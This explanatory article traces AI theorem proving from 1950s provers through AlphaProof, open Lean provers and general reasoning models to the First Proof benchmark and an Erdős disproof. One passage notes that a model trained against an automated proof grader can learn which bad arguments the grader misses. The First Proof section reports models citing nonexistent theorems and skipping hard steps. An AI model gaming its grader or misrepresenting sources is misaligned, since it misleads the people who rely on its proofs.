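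For the hardest problems this was still not enough, because AlphaProof found so few proofs that it had almost nothing to learn from. It therefore generated a large number of related problems and trained on those. Rute (2024), reporting on an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind, gives examples such as the same statement for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some bound. A proof of an easier version may contain an idea that the full problem needs, and training on it improves the network for the next attempt. Hubert and colleagues call the method test-time reinforcement learning and say that it can involve millions of variants of one problem. The checker's feedback acts as a training reward because it changes the network's weights, but it also resembles search feedback because the purpose is to solve a single problem.

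At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the six problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required finding an answer before proving it correct. Problem 2, for instance, asked for all pairs of numbers (a, b) with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could also run Python programs, gave AlphaProof hundreds of candidate answers, and the right one was among them in every case. This explanation comes from the Nature article, which a reader quotes in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum.

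AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest in the contest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system, proved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The four solutions earned full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, so the score would have been lower under the contest's nine-hour limit.

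Kripner and Straka collected figures for how much computing AlphaProof used, measured in TPU-days (one day of work by one of Google's AI chips). Translating the problems took 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main reinforcement learning, which took 80,000. Training on variants took a further 500 TPU-days for each problem.

### The same method on a small budget

In NanoProof (October 2026), Kripner and Straka try to rebuild this kind of system with the resources of a university group. They trained a network with a billion weights from scratch, using four graphics processors for 16 hours of supervised training and four others for 45 hours of reinforcement learning. The practice problems were about 97,000 formal statements from NuminaMath-LEAN, a public collection.

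NanoProof solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems within 16 attempts. Two earlier systems of the same type, HyperTree Prof Search and ABEL, scored lower and used roughly 90 and 7 times as much computing, respectively. Kripner and Straka estimate that NanoProof used 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in total and AlphaProof used 2.4 × 10²⁵, about 63,000 times as many. This ratio somewhat overstates NanoProof's efficiency, because its problems came ready-made, while AlphaProof's total includes both the translation and the training on variants. However, AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning alone used about 17,000 times as much computing as all of NanoProof.

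NanoProof is also far weaker than AlphaProof. Kripner and Straka say it isn't strong enough for Olympiad or Putnam problems, so its low cost doesn't show that AlphaProof's results could have been achieved cheaply. But it gives other researchers a complete system to inspect, including the data and training code, which nobody had released for this type of prover.

A prover can waste effort even when every reward is correct. For example, NanoProof first proved that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) with 30 tactics, most of which rearranged the formula to no purpose. Lean accepts such a proof as readily as a concise one. Before the proof was used for training, a separate program removed every unnecessary tactic, leaving three. In one typical run, this program shortened 59% of all proofs longer than one tactic. The search also discarded 18% of otherwise valid tactics because they led back to a goal it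 was already trying to prove.

### Open provers that write whole proofs

While AlphaProof remained closed, other groups released provers that anyone could download, most of them language models that wrote whole proofs. In Kim and Yun's tests, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model of this kind, solved 48% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts. The table gives the results that Leang and colleagues list for its successors. The numbers in brackets are attempts per problem, and the last column is out of PutnamBench's 672 problems.

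| Prover (billions of weights) | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, best result | PutnamBench, problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover Preview (72) | 68.9% | 80.7% (8,192) | – |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (671) | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192) | 47 (1,024) |
| Kimina-Prover (70) | 84.0% | 92.2% (test-time training) | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (32) | 88.1% | 92.6% (1,024, with repair) | 86 (184, with repair) |
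| Pythagoras-Prover (32) | 89.8% | 93.0% (2,048) | 93 (2,048) |

The first four date from 2025 and the last from June 2026. Progress on MiniF2F was fast and did not come from larger models, since the two best have less than a twentieth as many weights as DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 introduced a good way around the problem of rare success. According to the Harvard slides, a large reasoning model first outlines the proof in Lean, with a "sorry" in place of each difficult part, and a smaller prover then fills in the gaps. Suppose a proof has five parts and the prover has a 25% chance of proving each. Its chance of proving all five in one attempt is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If it can make 32 attempts at each part separately, it will almost certainly prove all five within 160 attempts, whereas 160 attempts at the whole proof would have only a 14% chance of success. This calculation assumes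 that the outline is right, and finding the right outline may be most of the work for a hard theorem. One proof the system found this way, for a 1992 Olympiad problem, is about 280 lines long.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that Kimina-Prover, like AlphaProof, could keep training while it worked on a particular problem. Goedel-Prover-V2 could instead use Lean's error messages to repair its proofs. With 32 attempts, this raised the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57. Leang and colleagues argue that repair becomes less useful as the number of attempts grows, because a corrected proof often keeps the bad idea of the first draft. Their prover starts again each time. Using about the same amount of computing, by their estimate, it solved 88 PutnamBench problems, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2. That gap is small, and the two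 models differ in more than how they handle errors.

Lean's main role in training Pythagoras-Prover was to filter examples for the model to imitate, rather than to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Leang and colleagues took existing mathematics problems in English, used a program to translate them into Lean, and ran Goedel-Prover-V2 on the translations. They kept the proofs that Lean accepted, which together with material for harder problems came to about 800,000 examples, and trained their model to imitate them in order of difficulty. The reinforcement learning that followed brought only modest gains. Leang and colleagues see this as a sign of how good the examples were, which could also mean that the new model had already inherited much of what Goedel-Prover-V2 learned from Lean.

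The last stage of training even skipped the check by Lean, which would have taken too much computing. A language model rewrote the known problems in various ways, Pythagoras-Prover wrote one proof for each new version, and the proofs went straight into the training data. Lean accepted 87.8% of a random sample of 2,000, so about one example in eight was wrong, but the model still had the best results in the table.

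Leang and colleagues used similar rewriting to test how much the MiniF2F scores depend on the exact problems. All five provers they tried did worse on the altered versions. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell from 88.1% to 83.6%. The larger Pythagoras-Prover fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, even though it had trained on problems altered in similar ways. A few points of the published scores may therefore come from familiarity with the benchmark, but most of the ability carries over to the altered problems.

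PutnamBench was a much harder test. Leang and colleagues report solving 93 of its 672 problems (14%), which they describe as the best result of any open prover. Seed-Prover, a closed system from ByteDance, had already solved 331. Within months, systems began to report solving all 672, and five had done so by the end of September 2026, according to the list in *Numina Fuse* (2026). One of the five was built on the general model DeepSeek V4. Another, described in Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), took an average of six hours and $74 per problem.

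## Why was automated theorem proving slow to advance?

Automated theorem provers are almost as old as electronic computers. In 1954, seventy years before AlphaProof's Olympiad medal, Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube machine in Princeton to decide statements about the addition of whole numbers. He later said the program's greatest success was proving that the sum of two even numbers is even.

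### Provers that did not learn

Davis's program followed a fixed procedure, but the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1956, used rules of thumb meant to imitate how people look for proofs. Yang and colleagues call it the first AI program. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. But rules of thumb can miss a proof that exists, so the program's failure to find one didn't mean that a statement was unprovable.

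In 1965 John Alan Robinson published a systematic method called resolution. The program assumes that the theorem is false and combines this assumption with the axioms until it reaches a contradiction. Suppose the theorem is that 12 is even, and the program has these three lines:

1. For every x, either x is not divisible by 4 or x is even.
2. 12 is divisible by 4.
3. 12 is not even (the assumption).

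Setting x = 12 in line 1 and combining the result with line 3 gives "12 is not divisible by 4", which contradicts line 2. Earlier programs tried one value of x after another, whereas Robinson's method finds x = 12 by comparing lines 1 and 3.

With unlimited time and memory, a systematic search of this kind finds a proof of any statement that follows from the axioms. If the statement doesn't follow, the search may run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms, so no improvement to the program can rule this out. There is also no general formula for how long a proof might have to be, because with one, a program could try every proof up to that length and then stop with an answer. As a result, someone whose search has run for a week can't tell whether the proof is a minute away or doesn't exist.

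Looking for a disproof at the same time as a proof doesn't always help. For example, the law xy = yx holds in some groups (a kind of algebraic system) and fails in others, so the axioms for groups neither prove nor refute it.

The best-known success of these provers came in 1996 and concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Write + for "or" and n for "not". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins conjectured that every law of Boolean algebra follows from two simple rules, that the order and the grouping of a sum don't matter, and one equation:

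n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

It is easy to check that Boolean algebra obeys this equation, but hard to derive all the other laws, such as n(n(x)) = x, from it. Robbins couldn't do it, and neither could the logician Alfred Tarski or the many students and colleagues he gave the problem to.

*Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that EQP, a prover William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, found the proof after about eight days on one processor. S. Winker had already shown by hand, in the early 1980s, that it would be enough to prove that some c and d satisfy n(c + d) = n(c), and EQP proved this. EQP could not write out its proof in full detail, so McCune used the proof to guide an older prover, Otter, to a detailed version. A very simple program then checked that version, an early use of a checker to certify a proof.

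McCune also had to steer the search. When order and grouping don't matter, two equations can fit together in an enormous number of ways, so McCune had EQP consider only the simplest. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation* reports that this in some cases cut the inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens. The restriction could also have ruled out every proof. He ran fourteen searches of several days each, about five weeks of computing in total, and adjusted the settings as he went. Marciszewski's *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (1997) quotes him as saying that it was not simply a matter of "giving the conjecture and pushing a button".

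The Robbins problem also suited an automated prover unusually well, because the prover needed only three short equations. In most of mathematics, a proof can use any of thousands of earlier theorems, and each adds a possible move at every step.

### How a search grows

If a proof takes 30 steps and the program has 10 choices at each step, there are 10³⁰ possible paths. A computer that tried a billion paths every second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all.

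A guide that usually picks the right step needs far fewer attempts. If it is right 80% of the time, its chance of getting all 30 steps right is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.0012, so it finds the proof about once in 800 attempts. The table gives the same calculation for other guides and for a proof twice as long.

| Chance of picking the right step | 30-step proof | 60-step proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (blind choice among 10) | 1 in 10³⁰ | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
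| 80% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 650,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 24 | 1 in 560 |
| 95% | 1 in 5 | 1 in 22 |

These figures assume that there is only one proof and that a single wrong step makes the attempt fail. Real searches do better because most theorems have several proofs and a checker rejects many bad steps immediately, although it doesn't reject a valid step that doesn't help prove the theorem.

McCune's restriction on EQP was a hand-written guide for one kind of problem. A neural network might instead learn a guide from existing proofs. The first such networks were used for narrow tasks, such as predicting which theorems in a library would be useful. Yang and colleagues credit Holophrasm, a prover for the formal language Metamath, with first showing that deep neural networks could guide the whole search.

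### GPT-f and its successors

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-f, which used a language model as the guide. GPT-f also worked in Metamath, where every step consists of citing an earlier theorem and stating what to substitute for its variables. For example, to prove 3 + 2 = 5, the prover can cite the rule that two things are equal if both equal a third. It must then supply the third thing, 4 + 1, which leaves two easier goals. A mechanical procedure has no obvious way to come up with 4 + 1, but a language model can write it directly.

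In the final test, GPT-f searched for each proof up to 32 times. Each search could work on up to 256 goals and propose 32 steps for each, for a maximum of 262,144 proposed steps per theorem. Within that limit, it proved 56.22% of about a thousand theorems that Polu and Sutskever had kept out of its training, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system. The maintainers of Metamath's library also accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs because they were shorter than the existing ones.

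Gains were smaller over the next few years. On the MiniF2F competition problems, an early version of GPT-f for Lean solved 29.2% in 2021 with 8 attempts at each problem. Polu and colleagues raised this to 36.6% in 2022 with 64 attempts, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 reached 48% in 2024 with 32. Roughly a year later, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1%, also with 32 attempts, a gain of about 40 percentage points compared with about 19 over the previous three years.

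Whether automated theorem proving was late depends on what it is compared with. Yang and colleagues quote Hao Wang, a pioneer of the 1950s and 60s, who wanted to give a machine ordinary textbooks as outlines and have it fill in every gap. The field was decades behind that hope. Neural provers improved slowly from 2020 to 2024 compared with what came next, and compared with the idea that each round of training should make the next one more productive. But most forecasters had expected even slower progress, and AI won Olympiad gold years before the dates they gave. The low rate of improvement from 2020 to 2024 still needs explaining.

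Researchers have offered at least six explanations for the slow progress. Comparing when each obstacle eased with when results improved provides a rough test of them. An obstacle that disappeared shortly before results improved may have been holding provers back, but one that was still there when they improved can't have been decisive. The test is weakest for 2024 and 2025, when several obstacles shrank at once.

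### Little formal text to learn from

Language models improve with more training text, but there was very little formal mathematics to train them on. Polu and Sutskever called Metamath's library of about 38,000 proofs scarce by the standards of deep learning, although it was one of the largest formal libraries. Even in 2024, Yang and colleagues noted that a collection of proofs in six formal languages came to only 500 megabytes. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning*, Kontorovich (2023) compared perhaps 10 million pieces of formal training data with the trillions used to train a model like GPT-4. He conjectured that this shortage was the main obstacle to AI help with proofs, and that progress required orders of magnitude more formal mathematics.

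The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture gives an idea of how much work it would take for people to write all this. The conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 using long computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on the proof for years. They quit from exhaustion, Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024). The full proof appeared in print almost eight years after Hales submitted it.

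Hales had meanwhile lost patience, and in January 2003 he announced a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check in place of the referees. He and his collaborators finished on 10 August 2014, according to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*. The project took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines. A computer can check the main text in about five hours, not counting three large calculations that have to be verified separately.

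At that rate, one person writes 25,000 lines a year, so a trillion lines would take 40 million work-years and a billion would take 40,000. Kontorovich considered it obvious that humans alone will never write a trillion lines of formal mathematics, and concluded that AI had to become good at formalizing known mathematics before it could help with new problems.

Lean's library grew from 161,483 theorems in late 2024 to about 270,000 in May 2026, far short of orders of magnitude, so formal proofs written by people were still scarce when provers improved. AlphaProof got around this shortage by finding its own proofs and training on them. The idea that provers needed a lot of formal text, no matter who wrote it, fits AlphaProof but fits badly with the general models that won Olympiad gold by writing in English. Kontorovich had also conjectured that models trained on natural language alone would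 not reason reliably at the level of professional mathematicians. The results of 2026 make this hard to defend, though general models also train on code and may have seen some Lean.

Results from GPT-f had already suggested that training on other text could help. A model with about 700 million weights proved 31.58% of the test theorems when trained only on formal proofs, and 42.56% when first trained on web pages, code and mathematical papers. The choice of formal examples also mattered. Adding 100 computer-generated proofs for each of several types of arithmetic raised a smaller model's success at nine-digit addition from 13% to 78%.

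### Few formal problems of suitable difficulty

A prover that finds its own proofs can do without human proofs, but it still needs statements to prove that are neither trivial nor far too hard. Formal libraries contain few such statements because their contributors want general theorems, not exercises.

Polu and colleagues tested this explanation with inequalities that a program had built by combining well-known ones. Deeper nesting, up to six levels, made the problems harder. A model that trained on its own successes proved 6 of the 800 problems at the deepest level, though nobody had shown it a proof of that difficulty, while a model that made repeated attempts without further training proved none. A graded supply of problems could thus help a prover solve problems that more searching alone did not.

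Polu and colleagues then formalized 327 exercises by hand, most of them from two textbooks for school competitions. The model solved only 100, and they suspected that the jumps in difficulty between problems were too large. Together, these exercises and the inequalities raised the model's score on the MiniF2F test problems from 35.2% to 36.6%.

In January 2025, Jiang was still asking the Lean community to build a large collection ranging from easy competition problems to open questions (*on doing RL against Lean R1-style*, 2025). By then Google DeepMind had its own collection, tens of millions of machine-translated statements on which it had trained AlphaProof. Large public collections and better open provers followed.

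This explanation fits the timing well, because translation on this scale only became possible with large language models. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which such a model, given fewer than five examples, translated about 30% of competition problems correctly. Earlier methods had mostly needed large collections of matching informal and formal statements, which hardly existed. But AlphaProof also used far more computing than its predecessors, so it's unclear how much of its success came from the translated problems.

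### Missing definitions

Before a prover can work on a statement in Lean, somebody has to define everything the statement mentions. In May 2025, Nguyễn asked on the Lean community's forum what stood in the way of formal provers (*Current state of AI for Mathematics*, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, lacked most of the definitions used in modern research, so most open problems could not be stated in Lean. Mathlib was growing, but contributions were arriving faster than volunteers could review them.

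The libraries had gaps because few mathematicians used proof assistants for many years. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, explains that formalizing a proof took much longer than writing it on paper. This was partly because the libraries were so thin that mathematicians had to formalize the basics before they could reach anything new.

Missing definitions can't explain why provers did badly on competition problems, though. GPT-f's successors failed on MiniF2F problems even though the whole benchmark was already written in Lean. Polu and Sutskever also said in 2020 that even Metamath had the background for most Olympiad and undergraduate problems.

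Missing definitions are a more plausible explanation for research mathematics, but the timing doesn't fit. Mathlib, which had 82,847 definitions in late 2024, kept growing, but AI systems settled open problems by working in English while it still had large gaps. Those gaps limited what a *formal* prover could attempt, and so perhaps the reasons to build one, but they didn't hold back AI mathematics as a whole.

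### The length of formal proofs

Every extra step in a formal proof is another chance to go wrong. Polu and Sutskever gave this as a weakness of Metamath, where they estimated that a formal text is 10 to 20 times as long as the informal original, compared with one to three times in Lean and similar systems. Adding two 18-digit numbers took 94 steps on average in Metamath, while Lean can do it with a single tactic. Even a model that chose the right step 99% of the time would complete 94 steps without a mistake in only 39% of attempts.

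Partly for this reason, OpenAI soon moved to Lean, where proofs are typically a tenth as long. Lean's tactics can do much of the search. One inequality proof that OpenAI published in 2022 is a single line, in which the model calls the tactic nlinarith and supplies three squares, (b − a)², (c − b)² and (c − a)², which can't be negative. The tactic does the remaining algebra. Finding the right squares is a real contribution, but a much smaller task than writing out the proof.

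Proof length does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The move to Lean helped by making proofs shorter, which removed most of the length problem, but progress in Lean was still slow from 2021 to 2024. Later provers could also write long proofs, such as the 280 lines that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote for an Olympiad problem.

### Weak planning of long arguments

Polu and colleagues thought their model's main weakness was that it could not chain "more than 2 or 3 non-trivial steps" of reasoning. Individual steps often impressed them, but hard Olympiad problems need many such steps in a row. By the end of training, its proofs of theorems from Lean's library averaged only 4.0 tactics. The model could propose intermediate results to prove first, but these usually took only a few steps to prove and did little to change the structure of the proof.

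One remedy was to start from a plan in ordinary language. *FIMO* (2023), which presents difficult competition problems in Lean, describes a 2022 method called Draft, Sketch, and Prove. It turns an informal proof, written by a person or a language model, into a formal outline and leaves the gaps to an automated prover. Later provers work in much the same way, so the idea came well before good results. The outlines were the weak point. At the end of 2024, Yang and colleagues still considered it a significant challenge for language models to break a realistic goal, or sometimes even a single step of an informal proof, into smaller parts.

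In the discussion that Nguyễn started, Joseph Myers and Alex Meiburg suggested that models might be bad at discovering proofs because published papers leave out the ideas that their authors tried and abandoned. A model that learns from papers sees finished arguments but very little of how people found them. Meiburg pointed out that the builders of reasoning models had faced the same problem, because people rarely write down how they notice a mistake and change course. He guessed that the large laboratories had written artificial examples to get the training started, and he expected something similar to work for mathematical discovery.

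The timing supports this explanation. OpenAI's o1, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering, appeared in 2024. Most of the open provers that improved so much in 2025 were built on models of this kind or used them to write outlines. The general models that won Olympiad gold did all their planning in English.

AlphaProof does not fit easily with the explanation that early provers failed because they planned badly, since it earned its medal by searching one tactic at a time. But it needed up to three days for a problem, which suggests that a very large search can make up for some lack of planning. The explanation is also close to circular, because nobody measured how well the early provers planned except by whether they proved hard theorems.

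### Little money or attention

The early neural provers were small projects by the standards of large laboratories. Polu and colleagues used a model with 774 million weights, when OpenAI already had GPT-3 with 175 billion. Their full training took the equivalent of about 2,000 days on one A100 graphics processor. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning took the equivalent of 80,000 days on one Google chip, and translating its problems took even more computing time. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

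OpenAI had some reason not to spend more on theorem provers, because it could not be sure that making them larger would improve them, as it could with chatbots. GPT-f did slightly worse with 1.5 billion weights, scoring 42.39%, than with about 700 million, scoring 42.56%. Two years later, Polu and colleagues found that a larger model did better on a single attempt, but that spending the same computing on extra attempts with a smaller model was often more effective.

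Interest grew before the breakthrough. Yang and colleagues report that the number of publications almost doubled in 2023 and was likely to double again in 2024. Marblestone mentions that Harmonic raised $75 million. Money remained an obstacle for groups outside the large companies. Jiang worried that the open-source community would never be able to pay for the training. He first said it would cost tens of millions of dollars, then perhaps one million, but stressed that both figures were guesses.

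Lack of money is a good candidate for the cause, because the spending on AlphaProof came just before its medal, but a small project can now do much better than a fairly expensive one did in 2022. NanoProof's two stages of training took the equivalent of about ten days on one graphics processor, and it solved 50.8% of the MiniF2F test problems with 16 attempts at each. Polu and colleagues' 2022 model needed roughly 200 times as many processor-days to reach 36.6% with 64 attempts. Faster chips probably account for part of the difference, and NanoProof also had a large public collection of formal problems to train on.

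## Why did models that reason in ordinary language overtake formal provers?

General reasoning models caught up with formal provers by writing proofs in English, while the provers' builders were raising their scores on Lean benchmarks. In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's general model scored 35 of 42 points, enough for gold, within the contest's time limits.

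### Olympiad gold in prose

The core team was three OpenAI researchers, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, who described the work in an interview with Sequoia Capital. The final stretch of work took about two months, though they relied on models and training software that many others at the company had built. Colleagues had doubts, and about two months before the contest one colleague put the chance of gold below one in three.

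Wei called the style of the model's proofs "a little atrocious", and the team posted them unedited. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each proof and agreed on every grade. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's model solved the sixth problem. OpenAI's model used a lot of computing on it, then said it did not have a solution. This was useful because mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models produced convincing but wrong arguments when they were stuck.

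In July 2026, AI models achieved perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported one for a model from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, and ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported another for Huawei's system.

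### Training on proofs without a proof checker

The simplest way to train a model without Lean is to reward it for matching known final answers. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, point out that every answer in FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level questions, is a whole number or a formula, which makes the problems suitable for reinforcement learning.

Checking only a model's final answer rewards its reasoning indirectly. For example, the only prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime is 3. A model can find this answer by trying 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 and guessing that the pattern continues, and it earns the same reward as a model with a proof. Most hard problems have answers that are more difficult to guess, so over thousands of problems sound reasoning earns more reward than guesswork. But the model gets no practice in writing an argument that convinces a reader.

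For that, a developer can have a second language model grade the written proof against a rubric, which lists what a good solution must contain. A rubric for the problem about primes might give one point for the answer, four for showing that p² + 2 is a multiple of 3 for every other prime, and two for noting that this multiple is larger than 3 and so can't be prime. The grader also gives partial credit, which Lean's verdict on a whole proof does not.

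The weakness is that the grader makes mistakes, and they matter most when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the grader accepts 95% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones. If a fraction p of the attempts are correct, the share of rewarded proofs that are wrong is

0.05(1 − p) / (0.05(1 − p) + 0.95p).

The last column of the table shows what happens if a proof has to pass three independent gradings.

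| Correct attempts | Rewarded proofs that are wrong, one grading | Three gradings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 84% | 1.4% |

If each proof were graded only once and the problems were very hard, the model would mostly learn from wrong proofs. Grading each proof several times helps a great deal in theory but less in practice, because copies of the same grader tend to overlook the same errors. The model being trained can also learn which kinds of bad argument the grader misses.

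Besides improving training, a developer can use more computation on each problem. Sequoia Capital's interviewer described a roughly thousandfold increase in reasoning time, from about six seconds to about a hundred minutes. Brown said OpenAI had also run more computation in parallel. When a model makes many attempts at once without Lean to check them, that model or another one has to judge which attempt is good. Long reasoning also slows research. Brown said that testing a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours, or about two months.

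Terence Tao said in June 2025 that nobody could hire enough people to grade Olympiad-level proofs, which was reasonable if training needed human graders. In The Decoder's view, both Tao and prediction-market bettors had assumed that experts would have to give feedback at every step. OpenAI did hire people to grade the exam itself, but that took only 15 gradings, with three graders for each of five proofs. Brown declined to go into much detail about the techniques, so it isn't clear what replaced human graders in training, though a grading model is an obvious candidate.

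### First Proof

Contest problems are written for students to solve within hours, so an Olympiad gold medal is weak evidence that a model can do research. First Proof, a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026, tests models on questions from mathematicians' own work. Abouzaid and colleagues published ten questions that they had already answered, with proofs of about five pages or less. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, so a model could not have memorized them. The mathematicians posted the answers in encrypted form and made them readable about a week later.

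This first round had no formal grading. According to The Sociable, publicly available models produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but experts found only two to be correct. OpenAI tried an unreleased model that was still in training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) judged five of the model's ten proofs likely to be correct and withdrew a claim about a sixth. The result reflects some human help, because people sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clarification after experts commented, and picked the best of several attempts.

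The second round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran every system themselves, allowing one attempt at ten new problems, 24 hours and no human input. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt for each problem. The other entrants were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to split up a problem, draft a solution and check the work.

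Thirty experts refereed the written solutions as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had produced each one. At least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions to fix a mathematical error counted as minor only if the referee was sure that a specialist could make them without further review. A correct proof could not fail because of clumsy writing or missing citations.

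| System | Main model | Problems passed, out of 10 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil submitted nothing for problem 6 because of server errors at OpenAI, and technical faults also hurt the Princeton run.

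The time people had needed to solve a problem was a poor guide to whether the models could solve it. Problem 6, about the structure of certain lattices, had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, and two systems solved it with essentially no flaws. Problem 4, in geometry, had taken its author about two weeks of part-time work, and every system failed. Similarity to published work was a better guide. The three systems that solved problem 2 all adapted a recent proof of a related theorem by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. Two of them reused even the labels in his paper without citing it. But ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, on random processes, used a new approach that impressed the referees and along the way proved slightly more than the human solution did.

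Many of the failures were of a kind that Lean would have caught. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On problem 3, two systems relied on lemmas that don't appear in the works they cited. Referees repeatedly found that the models wrote out routine parts in great detail and then passed over the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments". In Lean, a proof can't cite a theorem that isn't in the library or proved in the file. A grader reading prose has to notice the gap, and in one solution to problem 5 the error was subtle enough that a non-expert would have struggled to find it.

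By the third round, in October 2026, the models had improved a lot. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil answered nine of ten new problems correctly for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone answered seven for $36. The organizers say each solved two more than in the second round, though this comparison apparently credits ProofCouncil with the problem it lost to server errors. Every problem was solved by at least one system, even though the human proofs could now be up to 12 pages long. This time the organizers deducted points for wrong answers, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they had no proof.

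First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists one system built on a model that anyone can download, Kimi K3. It cost about $2,000 to run, but all its solutions contained major errors, so extra computation evidently can't make up for a weak model. Citations were also still a problem, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions were judged to have adequate ones.

### The unit distance problem

First Proof uses questions that somebody has already answered. The clearest early case of a general model settling a prominent open problem came on 20 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

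If n points are spaced one unit apart along a line, n − 1 pairs are at distance 1. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n such pairs, and shrinking the grid can give more. In a grid with spacing 1/√65, two points are at distance 1 if one lies a steps across and b steps up from the other, with a² + b² = 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², and the two numbers in each sum can be swapped and either can be negative, every point away from the edge has 16 partners. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 8n pairs.

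The choice of 65 comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where i is the square root of −1. The primes 5 and 13 both split into two factors there, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Combining the factors in different ways gives different points at the same distance from zero, for example

(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i.

Including another prime that splits, such as 17, doubles the number of partners to 32. But the grid then has to be larger, or too many points will be near the edge, and each further prime is bigger than the last. Balancing the two effects gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could produce substantially more pairs, and for almost 80 years most mathematicians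 agreed.

OpenAI's model found arrangements that do. It replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems whose richer symmetries produce many more pairs at distance 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, which algebraic number theorists knew well but nobody had expected to matter for this problem. The proof gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n and some fixed δ > 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

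That exponent is so small that even for 10¹⁰⁰ points, n^1.014 is only about 25 times n. But δ doesn't shrink as n grows, so the new arrangements' advantage over the old grid eventually exceeds any fixed factor. The exact growth rate is still unknown, since the best upper bound, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3).

OpenAI said the model was general-purpose, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or directed it at this problem in particular. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, in which the Fields medallist Tim Gowers called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

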